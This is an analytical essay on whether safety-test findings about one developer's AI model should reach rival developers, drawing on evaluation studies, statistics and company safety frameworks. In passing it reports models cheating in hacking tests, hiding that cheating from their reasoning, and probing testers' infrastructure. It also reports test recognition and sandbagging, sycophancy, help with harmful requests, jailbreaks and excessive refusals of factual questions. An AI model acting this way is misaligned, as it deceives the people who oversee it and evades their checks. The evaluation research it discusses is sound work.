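In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, each model had to find a hidden sequence of characters by hacking into a simulated system. AISI counted a model as cheating if it broke an explicit rule or went outside the task's scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. AISI used another AI model to flag cheating in the records of each run. It had refined this model to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples that staff had identified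 by hand. The model may still have missed cases, so AISI treats the figures as lower bounds.

Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates for each model over 475 runs:

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
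| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

The highest rate is less than twice the lowest, so someone who knew the result for only one of these models could have guessed fairly accurately that each of the others cheated in roughly one run in ten. This similarity supports a shared cause. So does AISI's remark that others had reported such behaviour in frontier models more than a year earlier, which suggests that it persists from one generation to the next.

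The details carried over less well. The models differed widely in how they tried to cheat. Some, for example, searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked systems outside the task. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, and concluded that the specifics of a model's training have a substantial influence. All three OpenAI models cheated more often than both Anthropic models, as one would expect if each company's training affected how often its models cheat. But with only five models, a clean split by company would happen by chance one time in five, so this is weak evidence.

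The ranking was different in the runs with live internet access that the AI Security Institute described in its incident report. In those runs, Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did. Mythos 5 is a different model from Mythos Preview, and the runs were not independent. Still, the lower cheating rates of Anthropic's models in one test are a poor basis for predicting that they will behave better in another.

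Rates from different studies are also hard to compare because researchers define cheating differently. *LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance* gave seven models a quiz and counted changing the program that ran it as cheating, but not reading its code. AISI counts probing the test software for the solution as cheating. The quiz experiment also ran each model only 25 times. A model that cheats 10% of the time would have about a 7% chance of never cheating in 25 runs, and its developer might then wrongly conclude that only other companies' models cheat.

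### Findings about testing

Lessons about how to test usually transfer best between models, because they come from the test rather than the model. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Models also often left the cheating out of their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. A developer that relies on questioning models or reading their chain of thought to catch cheating therefore has reason to worry that it will miss some, whichever model it builds.

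A finding can depend partly on how one company designed its model. Claude Opus 4.7 determines how much reasoning to write at each step, and it rarely wrote any for the action that counted as cheating. A company whose model always writes out its reasoning might catch more cheating. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left them out of this part of the analysis.

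AISI also had a warning from one of its own tests, which someone had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. This set off a security alert but caused no damage. Any developer that gives models difficult hacking tasks could make a similar mistake, and it can check its own tasks and security without knowing which model was involved.

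Other testers have had trouble with cheating too. AISI says that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman at CAISI, addresses the same problem. Several organisations with different tests have run into it, so a fault in any one test is an unlikely explanation.

### A misconfigured filter

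Suppose testers find that A's model answers dangerous chemistry questions in detail, and trace this to a filter that A switched off by mistake in one version of its app. This finding seems clearly specific to A's model. B uses different filters, and A's mistake gives B almost no reason to think that its own are off.

But the mistake also let the testers see how A's model behaves when its training is its only protection. If the model answered readily and accurately, B has some reason to suspect that its own model would do the same, especially given the DualChem results. B would then know that a lot depends on its filter working. It could check every version of its product for the same kind of mistake, probably within a day or two. And if A and B had bought the filter from the same supplier, and the supplier's default settings had caused the problem, the whole finding would apply to B.

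The GAO tests may include a real example. According to Brinsa, SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that it has separate moderation policies for registered, paying users in the United States. GAO's investigators had paid accounts, so some of Grok's responses may have depended on a policy that other companies do not have. Those companies could still learn from the finding that they should test every type of account they offer, not just the most heavily protected one.

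Separating these parts requires knowing the cause, and even the tested developer may not know enough to do it. After the GAO tests, Anthropic asked for any further detail that would let it reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. If A cannot reproduce a failure in its own product, B is unlikely to be able to tell from a short description whether its model has the same failure.

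### A model that recognises a test

Suppose testers discover that A's model can often recognise tests and follows the rules more closely when it does. A model might learn to recognise them from internet text about AI evaluations or from training in environments that resemble tests. Most leading developers' models have had similar exposure, so they can probably recognise tests too. The AI Security Institute notes existing research showing that models can sometimes tell testing from real use.

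How a model behaves once it recognises a test may well depend on its particular training. It might sandbag, meaning deliberately perform worse than it can. AISI found that models could do this when prompted to, including open models several generations behind the leading ones. As of its 2025 report, it had not seen any model do so unprompted during a test. The ability therefore seems widespread, but A's result would be poor evidence that B's model actually sandbags.

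A's finding would still be a reason for B to take less comfort from its own tests. B will get reassuring results whether its model always behaves well or does so only when it recognises a test, so B cannot dismiss A's finding on the grounds that it has seen nothing similar. It would need to make its tests more realistic, for example, or look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity. AISI tried using internal activity to detect sandbagging, and its detectors worked well on small models but were less accurate on a larger one doing a more complex task.

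The testers might also find that the model recognised the test from a clue, such as implausible company names in the simulated network. This finding would matter most to other developers that use the same test or build their simulations in the same way. A developer with more realistic simulations would have less to worry about, even if its model closely resembled A's.

### What tests of released models leave out

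All this evidence is about models that have already been released, a limitation that matters particularly for pre-deployment tests. The Trends Report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. GAO tested consumer products available in spring 2026, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. The companies had changed their safeguards by the time GAO's report came out. OpenAI said that when it gave GPT-6 Astra the same requests, the newer model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives, but nobody had independently checked this.

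Released models may resemble one another more than unreleased ones do. Once A releases a model, its rivals can use it, study it and adopt any methods A has published. Some of the similarity found in side-by-side tests could come from this copying. Before release, A may be the only company using a new training method, and a finding caused by that method would be weak evidence about B's current model. It might be stronger evidence about B's next model if B is about to adopt the same method.

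Testers also often have nothing to compare the most important findings with. When a model is the first to take over a whole network, testers cannot look for the same ability in other models of its generation unless other developers have given them access. The cheating study covered only two companies and the GAO tests four, all of them American, so they provide little evidence about developers with different methods or fewer resources. An institute that had several companies' unreleased models at the same time could run company A's test on company B's model to see whether the result carried over. B would then depend less on guesses based on A's results.

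## How much another developer's risk estimate should change

When testers find that developer A's model is more dangerous than expected, developer B should usually raise its risk estimate for its own model too, but by less than A does. How much less depends on how much of the uncertainty about the two models comes from shared causes. A simple statistical model makes this precise. The numbers below are illustrative, meant mainly to show which quantities matter.

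### The updating formula

Suppose the risk of each developer's model is a number, with higher numbers meaning more risk. Before any test, everyone expects A's and B's models to have the same risk. Each model's true risk differs from this expectation by the sum of two unknown amounts, a shared part and an own part. The shared part is the same for both models and might arise, for instance, because current training methods produce models better at hacking than anyone thought. The own part is separate for each model, so A's own part, which might come from its private hacking exercises, can't be used to predict B's. A test measures A's risk with some noise, because testers have limited time and models perform unevenly. Assume that the shared part, the two own parts and the noise are independent, average zero and follow normal distributions (bell curves).

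Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how uncertain each amount is. The formula then follows in three steps:

1. The surprise is the difference between A's test result and the expected result. It is the sum of the shared part, A's own part and the noise, so its variance is the sum of their three variances.
2. Nobody can see which of the three caused the surprise. The best guess divides it among them in proportion to their variances, because an amount that could easily have been large probably contributed more than one that is almost always small.
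3. B's model has the shared part, but not A's own part or the noise in A's test. B should therefore change its estimate only by the portion of the surprise that goes to the shared part:

change in B's estimate = surprise × shared variance / (shared variance + own variance + noise variance)

For A, the calculation is the same except that the numerator is the shared variance plus A's own variance.

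Let the total variance of each model's risk be 2 and the variance of the noise 0.5, and suppose that A's result is 2 units worse than expected. A should raise its estimate by 2 × 2 / 2.5 = 1.6 units. B's change depends on how much of the total variance of 2 is shared:

| Shared part of the risk variance | Rise in B's estimate | Fall in B's uncertainty (variance) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.44 | about 65% |
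| 50% | 0.8 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.16 | about 1% |

The last column comes from a related formula, in which B's variance falls by the square of the shared variance divided by the same sum as before. When half the risk variance is shared, the fall is 1 / 2.5 = 0.4, or 20% of the original 2. Because the shared variance is squared, the fall in B's uncertainty shrinks much faster than the change in its estimate as the shared part gets smaller. B's uncertainty falls by the same amount whatever the result, so B learns something even from a test of A's model that turns out exactly as everyone expected.

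B will normally have tested its own model as well, which weakens the effect of A's result. Suppose half the variance is shared, and B's own test was as accurate as the test of A's model and gave exactly the expected result. A's bad result then raises B's estimate by only about 0.19 units instead of 0.8. If B's test was much noisier, with a noise variance of 2, the rise is about 0.44. Careful government testing of A's model is therefore most informative for developers whose own tests are poor. In the invented network takeover case, B had stopped its test early, so its result should not have reassured it much.

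Results from more developers would help B further, but only with the part of the risk that the developers share. If half the variance is shared and B's own model has not been tested, one other developer's result cuts B's uncertainty by 20%, and four developers' results cut it by about 36%. Even an unlimited number could not cut it by more than 50%, because the rest is specific to B's model and can only be learned by testing it.

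The size of the shared part probably varies a lot between kinds of findings. The five models AISI tested attempted to cheat at fairly similar rates, for example, while the effort needed to jailbreak two systems differed about 40-fold. But a small spread between models does not by itself make A's result valuable to B. If everyone already knew roughly how often models cheat, a test of A's model could remove little shared uncertainty.

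AISI has a statistical method that could help to estimate these quantities. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) analyses test results at several levels, such as repeated attempts at a question, questions within a subject, and subjects within a model's overall performance. It estimates all the levels together, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark also informs the estimate for another. This is called partial pooling, and the updating formula is a very simple case of it. The method can also allow for differences between families of models from different developers. An institute with test results from several companies could use it to estimate how much risk varies between them, though with only four or five companies the estimate would be rough. AISI's web summary of the method mentions estimating correlations across related tasks and domains as a possible future extension.

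### The unilateralist's curse

The updating formula describes one developer learning from one test. A further problem arises when several developers face the same decision and each relies on its own estimate. If any of them can act alone, the one with the most optimistic estimate decides whether the action happens, even when all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

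In one of their examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and goes ahead, and the whole planet cools. This can go wrong even if every country wants what is best for everyone and is as likely to underestimate the benefits as to overestimate them. The more countries there are, the more likely it is that at least one overestimates the benefits by enough to go ahead.

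Suppose five developers are each deciding whether to release a model with a new hacking ability, and most of the harm follows once any one of them does. The true value of a release to the world is -1, so nobody should release. Each developer's estimate of this value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and each developer releases if its own estimate is positive.

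Each developer has about a 16% chance of overestimating the value by more than 1 and therefore releasing. The chance that all five hold back is 0.84^5, or about 42%. The chance that at least one releases is therefore about 58%, even though each developer alone would have made the right decision 84% of the time.

If the developers share their estimates and all act on the average, the probability of release falls to about 1.3%, because the average of five independent estimates has a standard deviation of only about 0.45 and is very unlikely to be off by more than 1. Bostrom and colleagues relate this to Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about group decisions. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, even though the highest estimate tends to rise further above it.

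In this example, pooling rarely stops a good release. If the true value is +1, the average of the five estimates is negative only about 1.3% of the time. Developers acting separately would almost never all hold back, so pooling does stop slightly more good releases, but that increase is small compared with the 57-percentage-point reduction in the probability of a harmful release.

Full participation matters a lot. If four developers pool their estimates and the fifth relies on its own, the probability of a harmful release is about 18%, most of it from the fifth developer. This is a reason to share findings with all developers facing the decision before they make it. Sharing among a few large companies would do less good if a comparable company outside the group were about to release a model.

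Developers who don't share results can still protect themselves by being more cautious. A developer can reason that its release makes a difference only if the others have held back, which suggests that they saw something worrying. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that under their assumptions, four actors who cannot communicate should each act only if their estimate is above 1, rather than above 0. Four developers following this rule would release a model with a true value of -1 about 9% of the time, compared with about 50% if each acted on any positive estimate. But they would also hold back a model with a value of +1 about 6% of the time. Pooling their estimates would reduce both error rates to about 2%.

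*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, develops this point with game theory, arguing that the curse in its full form affects only people who naively follow their own estimate. In one example, 15 people with equal stakes each have an impression that is right 75% of the time, and a fully rational person who thinks the action is good takes it only about 15% of the time. Even with that restraint, there is roughly a 43% chance that somebody takes a harmful action, while a majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Caution therefore helps, but much less than information would, and it requires each developer to guess how many others face the same decision.

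The curse can also work in reverse. If all five developers had to agree before any could release, the most pessimistic estimate would determine the outcome, and they would block a release with a true value of +1 about 58% of the time. A rule that every developer must stop after one alarming test result would have a similar fault. Pooling works because the developers weigh the results together rather than acting on the worst one alone.

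### Why sharing may help less than this

The example assumes that the developers' errors are independent. In practice, their tests may all be wrong in the same direction, as when A's and B's staff both stop too early, and averaging does not remove a shared error. *Evaluation Faking* (2025) describes one possible source of shared error. All eight large models in its main experiment changed their behaviour to some degree when they appeared to be under evaluation. Developers who averaged results from tests with this problem would become more confident without becoming much more accurate.

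The size of this effect is easy to calculate for the five developers. In each row below, a single developer's error still has a standard deviation of 1 and the true value of release is still -1, but a different portion of the error variance is common to all the tests:

| Error variance common to all tests | Someone releases if each uses its own estimate | They release if all use the average |
|---|---|---|
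| None | 58% | 1.3% |
| Half | 41% | 10% |
| All | 16% | 16% |

When the tests share half their error variance, pooling still cuts the probability of a harmful release by about three quarters, but adding more developers could not reduce it below about 8%. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed more generally that several sources with related errors are only as informative as a smaller number of independent sources. Here, the five developers' tests are worth fewer than two independent tests.

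Five test scores from five companies may add little if all the companies used the same flawed test. It is more useful to share a finding that exposes the flaw, such as AISI's result that a small token limit hides much of a model's ability, because every developer can then correct an error that averaging the scores would have left in place. In the invented case, pooling the results of A's and B's short tests would only have strengthened their mistaken belief that neither model could take over a network.

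Developers may also disagree about what to do even if they agree about the risk. The model assumes that all of them want what is best for the world, but a company also gains revenue and prestige from a release. If a release's true value to the world is -1 and the company adds 1.5 for its own benefits, it will release even with a perfectly accurate estimate. A reader's comment on the essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* similarly objects that the result no longer follows if the actors' values differ or their incentives subtly bias them. A lone release may then reflect a difference in values that no amount of test data would resolve.

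Bostrom and colleagues note that when people with the same values disagree about the same evidence, the disagreement often persists after thorough briefings and joint discussion. The 1.3% figure applies only if every developer replaces its own estimate with the average. Simply receiving the others' results would probably have a smaller effect, since a developer might give more weight to its own tests, sometimes with good reason.

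If A's result is 2 units better than expected and half the variance is shared, B should lower its risk estimate by 0.8 units, the same amount it would raise it after an equally bad result. B may then release a model it would otherwise have held back. This is fine on average if B updates by the right amount. But B should not treat A's safe result as a result about its own model, because the part of B's risk that A doesn't share might still be high. Pooling also makes developers' errors more uniform, because all five release in the rare cases where the average of their estimates is wrongly favorable.

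*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects more broadly that acting alone has often been good for the world, citing examples such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who campaigned for hand-washing in hospitals. It argues that a general rule against unilateral action would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the historical record may favour unilateral action, but point out that other pressures to conform may have held people back too much. The objection is stronger against making developers defer to the group than against giving them better information, because a developer that sees everyone's results can still decide that the others are wrong.

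Existing institutions may also catch mistakes before they do much damage. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects. The researcher can usually pass it on to the next stage because drug development includes many later checks. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, which lack such protection, and he counts future AI as all three. A company has some protection with a closed model because it can withdraw the model after discovering a problem, but it cannot recall open weights from everyone who has downloaded them.

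### Findings that would not change a decision

A finding can change B's estimate considerably without changing what B does. *Value-of-Information*, a Stanford University teaching slide, gives the standard rule in decision theory that information has no value to a decision-maker if it will not change the decision.

Suppose B releases its model if its estimate of the risk is below 5 and delays otherwise. As before, half the risk variance is shared and A's result is 2 units worse than expected, so B's estimate rises by 0.8. Whether this matters depends on where B started:

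| B's estimate before | B's estimate after | B's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.8 | Release, as before |
| 4.5 | 5.3 | Delay instead of release |
| 6.0 | 6.8 | Delay, as before |

The rise is the same in each row, but the finding would change B's decision only in the middle one. The institute cannot know A's result before testing, so it has to plan using the probability that the result will change B's decision. If B starts at 4.5, this probability is about 21%. If B starts at 6, it is about 6%, because only a result much better than expected would persuade B to release. If B starts at 3, it is below 0.1%, because A's result would have to be more than 5 units worse than expected.

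Even a small update can therefore be valuable if a developer is close to its threshold, and a large one can be worthless if the developer is far from it. Real thresholds are rarely this sharply defined. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a danger threshold at 25% correct answers on a benchmark, where it makes little sense to treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky when both scores are uncertain. They recommend decision rules that account for that uncertainty.

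Under such a rule, a finding could change B's decision without changing its estimate. Suppose B releases only if its estimate plus one standard deviation is below 5. With an estimate of 3.7 and a variance of 2, the total is 5.11, so B delays. If A's result is then exactly as expected, B's estimate stays at 3.7 but its variance falls to 1.6, the total falls to 4.96, and B releases. An institute that shared only alarming findings would not provide this benefit.

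*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that testers establish which decisions depend on a test before they develop it. If the findings might go to several developers, testers would also have to ask what each developer could still change, such as its release date, its filters or the length of its own tests. A developer with no staff free to fix a problem may gain little from hearing about it. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a firm that received findings about its AI system every fortnight but changed the version in use only three times in five months. The firm may have lacked the capacity to make repairs, or it may have preferred to bundle them into a few updates.

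Competition could also stop a finding from having any effect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyses a winner-take-all race in which a catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower equally, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect either developer's decision. A finding that a disaster would be twice as bad as everyone thought would then change nobody's plans, even if they all believed it. It could even give a developer that considers itself safer than its rival more reason to get there first.

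That model describes an extreme kind of race. A company that expects to lose customers or face lawsuits if its own AI system causes harm has a reason to respond to bad news, and the model leaves that reason out. But while free information cannot make someone deciding alone worse off, it can make competing developers worse off, partly because a finding may also reveal how far a rival has got.

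## What other developers learn anyway, and whether developers act on findings

Developer B may find out what testers learned about A's model without any government telling it. A publishes a system card, B tests its own model, and some evaluators and engineers work with several companies' models over the years. If B learns most findings in these ways before it releases its model, premise 3 is false and confidentiality does little harm. Premise 4, that other developers would decide differently if they had the findings, needs separate evidence, because a company can learn of a problem and still not change its plans.

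### System cards

Other developers learn of findings most regularly through system cards, but a card normally comes out with the model. In the invented case, A postponed its release by three weeks to add filters while B was ten days from releasing, so A's card would have come too late for B. The delay is likely to be longest for serious findings, since they are the most likely to hold up a release. If A shelves the model, it may never publish a card.

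*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran them, and found that developers ran 68% themselves. Outside organisations ran the other 166 or so, a little over two per card, and government institutes ran only some of these.

Cards also differ in what they explain. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the chemical and biological tests in three of the most detailed model reports of spring 2025, those on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report gave some useful details that the other two left out. A missing detail can make a result nearly useless to B. As OpenAI pointed out in May 2026, a model's performance now depends partly on the "harness", the setup that determines how it uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers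 from mistakes. If A's card gives a hacking score without describing the harness, B cannot tell whether A's model is more dangerous or A's test is just better.

A also has a say in what its outside testers publish. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), evaluators who tested GPT-5 before release worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish that work. They could publish without approval only if they ran their own tests on the released model. OpenAI allowed the non-profit evaluator METR to publish its full report, but such permission depends on the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 12 companies it assessed had promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

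### One finding in two accounts

A developer's account of a government finding can differ from the government's own, as happened with AISI's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards. Before OpenAI released the model in April 2026, AISI's experts spent six hours testing its protections against hacking requests and found a universal jailbreak.

OpenAI said it had since addressed the problem, and that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). According to AISI, as summarised in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak had worked on all the malicious hacking queries OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks, and a configuration issue kept AISI from checking whether the final safeguards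 worked. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the issue was in the deployed version.

The two accounts are compatible, but B could draw different lessons from them. OpenAI's account suggests that a developer can fix such a vulnerability shortly before launch, while AISI's shows only that one developer tried to fix one. As reported, neither account describes the attack. B would learn that experts broke a rival's safeguards in a few hours, but it would still have to devise an attack to find out whether its own safeguards would fail too.

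### B's own tests

Good tests by B are probably the best substitute for A's results, and they come early enough to be useful. In the statistical example above, an accurate test of B's own model, with an unremarkable result, reduced the adjustment needed in response to A's bad result by about three quarters.

But government testers do find problems that companies' tests miss. In 2025 OpenAI put its safeguards against biological misuse through more than 5,000 hours of other internal and external testing, and AISI still produced more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. AISI's unusually deep access helped, so the two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent that year are a better example of what B might overlook. Under some conditions, the flaws let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's experts at first thought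 the flaws were useless to an attacker, and changed their minds only after combining the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent. B's staff could easily have found similar flaws in their own product and dismissed them as useless.

B's tests may also be getting less reliable. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that evaluations have many more sources of variation when they test a whole system instead of a single model, and more again when they test several agents working together. The noisier B's own tests are, the more B would gain from seeing A's result.

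### Evaluators and institute staff

People who test several companies' models can carry lessons from one to the next without revealing anyone's results. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations it did in partnership with the developers, including one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and one of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that September. METR's staff could use whatever they learned about designing tests from GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating when they tested Anthropic's model less than three months later.

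Few organisations can do this work, however. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also notes that outside assessors design and analyse their tests differently, which makes their results hard to compare. A developer that hires none of the experienced evaluators learns little this way. Evaluators bound by a nondisclosure agreement can give B a longer, better test, but they generally can't tell B why they lengthened it.

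*Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests that outside assessors could draw conclusions from a company's private evidence that others may see. But it predicts that the company would report most of the facts, so B would still depend on A's candour.

Government testers also improve their methods after each model. The AI Security Institute (AISI) appears to have done so after the July 2026 incidents, most of which involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. On 28 September, AISI published its simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra for unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains, and their subject suggests that they grew out of the July incidents. If so, a finding mostly about one company's model led to a test of another company's model in about two months, and OpenAI could learn about its own model directly instead of guessing from Anthropic's.

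This is probably the best of the informal channels, but it works only for companies that give the institute access. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI that September. A developer ten days from release also can't wait for testers to build a new evaluation.

### Staff who change employers

Staff who move between companies take their experience with them. In one week of April 2026, for example, Transformer reported that Rohan Anil had left Anthropic for Core Automation, a company founded by a former OpenAI vice-president. It also reported that Collin Burns, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had been in line to run CAISI until the Commerce Department changed its mind.

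An engineer who saw a short test miss a dangerous ability will probably run longer tests at their next job. This helps the new employer, but it depends on who moves and when. A company may also show a government's report to only a few people, who may have to keep its details confidential. Staff moves therefore spread general ideas about testing much better than they spread particular results about unreleased models.

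### The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies can also test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in June and early July 2025, each running its internal safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both ran the tests through developer APIs, and each company relaxed some external filters that would have interfered. They exchanged results privately, then published them on 27 August.

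*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. An AI agent based on Claude played users in thousands of simulated conversations, many of them long and strange, and another copy of Claude scored how the models behaved. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were often willing to help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks, and a simple direct request was usually enough. OpenAI's o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better. All the models except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, meaning they agreed with and praised the user too much, sometimes encouraging apparent delusions.

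OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when users tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. Without tools such as web browsing, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of factual questions, which avoided mistakes but made them less useful. On tests for scheming, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of bad behaviour.

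Both companies warned against precise comparisons. For example, Anthropic had built its setup for Claude, and two of the OpenAI models made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all conversations. A developer that tests a rival's model may therefore mistake the model's unfamiliarity with the test for a real difference between models. Similarly, Claude looked worse than o3 in one of OpenAI's jailbreak results until OpenAI allowed for the automatic grader's mistakes.

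It is unclear how much the companies learned. Anthropic said the exchange had shown it limitations in its own models and helped it improve its tests. OpenAI said the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on, though some of the scenarios were new to it. A company has an obvious reason to say it already knew about its faults, but if OpenAI's account is accurate, it already knew much of what a rival could tell it, which counts against premise 3.

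The exchange is a weak guide to pre-deployment findings, however, because these models were already public. Anthropic said that months of public use made further major surprises unlikely, and an unreleased model has no such record. The models were also ageing by the time other developers could read the results, since OpenAI had launched GPT-5 in early August. Both companies reported that their newer models did better on some of the weaknesses, but neither showed that the exchange caused the improvements.

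Bowman and colleagues expect such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. They think publishing the tests, and sometimes the results, would be an easier way to reach many developers. B could then run A's test on its own model, and would learn more from that than from A's score. But they say that much work on this kind of testing happens inside companies, which publish it late or not at all.

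### What safety frameworks promise

Most leading developers have published safety frameworks, policies that describe how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. In their assessment from December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them on 65 criteria, one of which was how firmly the company promised to share information with peers and governments. They gave these scores, among others:

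| Company | Score | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | Notify the US government if a model needs stronger protections; share worrying chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities with bodies such as AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 90% | Share threat intelligence with industry partners, and more detail with the country's government |
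| Amazon | 75% | Share threat patterns, responses and mitigations with other developers and government agencies |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | Lists the information it would share, but is vague about who would receive it |
| OpenAI | 10% | Work with government and industry bodies, without specifying what it would share |

Seven of the 12 companies scored 25% or less. The scores measure written promises, and a company may share more or less than it has promised. Even the high scores don't mean that B would hear what a government found in A's model, because the promises may cover other information, such as threat intelligence, which is often about what attackers are doing. Anthropic's promise comes closest to covering such findings, but it does not cover hacking, the only ability that the American government's 2026 testing framework was set up to examine.

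Developers can also weaken their promises. In several places, xAI's February 2025 framework said what the company "would" do, but the August version said only what it "may" do. Stelling and colleagues lowered the framework's score for information sharing partly for this reason.

Some frameworks are a more awkward problem for premise 4 because they let a company consider what its rivals are doing. Google DeepMind's framework allows it to justify a release by arguing that its model adds little risk compared with competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario. The Anthropic framework that the researchers scored said the company might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, though Anthropic has since issued a new version. Under rules like these, B could learn that A's model has a dangerous ability and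 poor safeguards, and conclude that its own model needs weaker safeguards.

Developer B might have some reason to relax its safeguards if attackers could use developer A's model instead, since B's safeguards would then prevent less harm. But A may be about to fix the problem found in its model, or may never release the model. If B relaxes its safeguards because of A's unfinished model, sharing the finding has made things worse.

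### The Belfer Center's count of responses

It is easier to see whether companies act on findings about their own models than on findings about rivals' models. In November 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published a large count of such responses, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler.

The researchers identified 1,120 distinct findings in 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 211 of these as adverse, meaning that the finding was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might point to a credible safety hazard under the developers' own public frameworks. Of these adverse findings, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

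For 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%, the researchers found no "specific and proportionate" public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. Policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, and just one of those cases involved binding action.

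These figures support the study's conclusion that there is little public evidence of companies consistently responding in ways outsiders can verify. They don't show that companies ignored 86% of the findings, because a company that fixed a problem without saying so, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluators, would count as not having responded. Outsiders don't know the true response rate, but it would be 57% instead of 14% if companies had quietly made proper fixes for half of those 154 findings.

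The sample also leaves out the findings at issue here, those that testers reported only to the developer. Companies may act on these more often, because the testers can explain the problem to the engineers before release, or less often, because nobody outside is watching. The study also counts only responses by the companies concerned, so the 14% excludes cases where B reads a report about A's model and improves its own filters.

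The study bears on premise 3 in another way. When A fixes a problem without saying so, its users may be safer, but B learns neither that the problem was worth fixing nor how to fix it. Private fixes would thus make companies look better on premise 4 while leaving other developers to miss more.

### Fixes after government tests

Some fixes made after government tests are publicly documented. OpenAI repaired the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within a business day. In response to AISI's reports in 2025, it also changed the product's engineering and how it enforced its policies, and trained its classifiers further. It used a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks to strengthen its monitoring and measure the improvement, and corrected configuration errors that had let harmful material pass in or out without triggering moderation.

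OpenAI reports that AISI thought the full system became substantially stronger. By the end of the most intensive period, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and its attempts set off many warnings, so an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before succeeding. CAISI also says its work with AISI led to concrete security improvements at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it refers readers to the companies' blog posts for the details.

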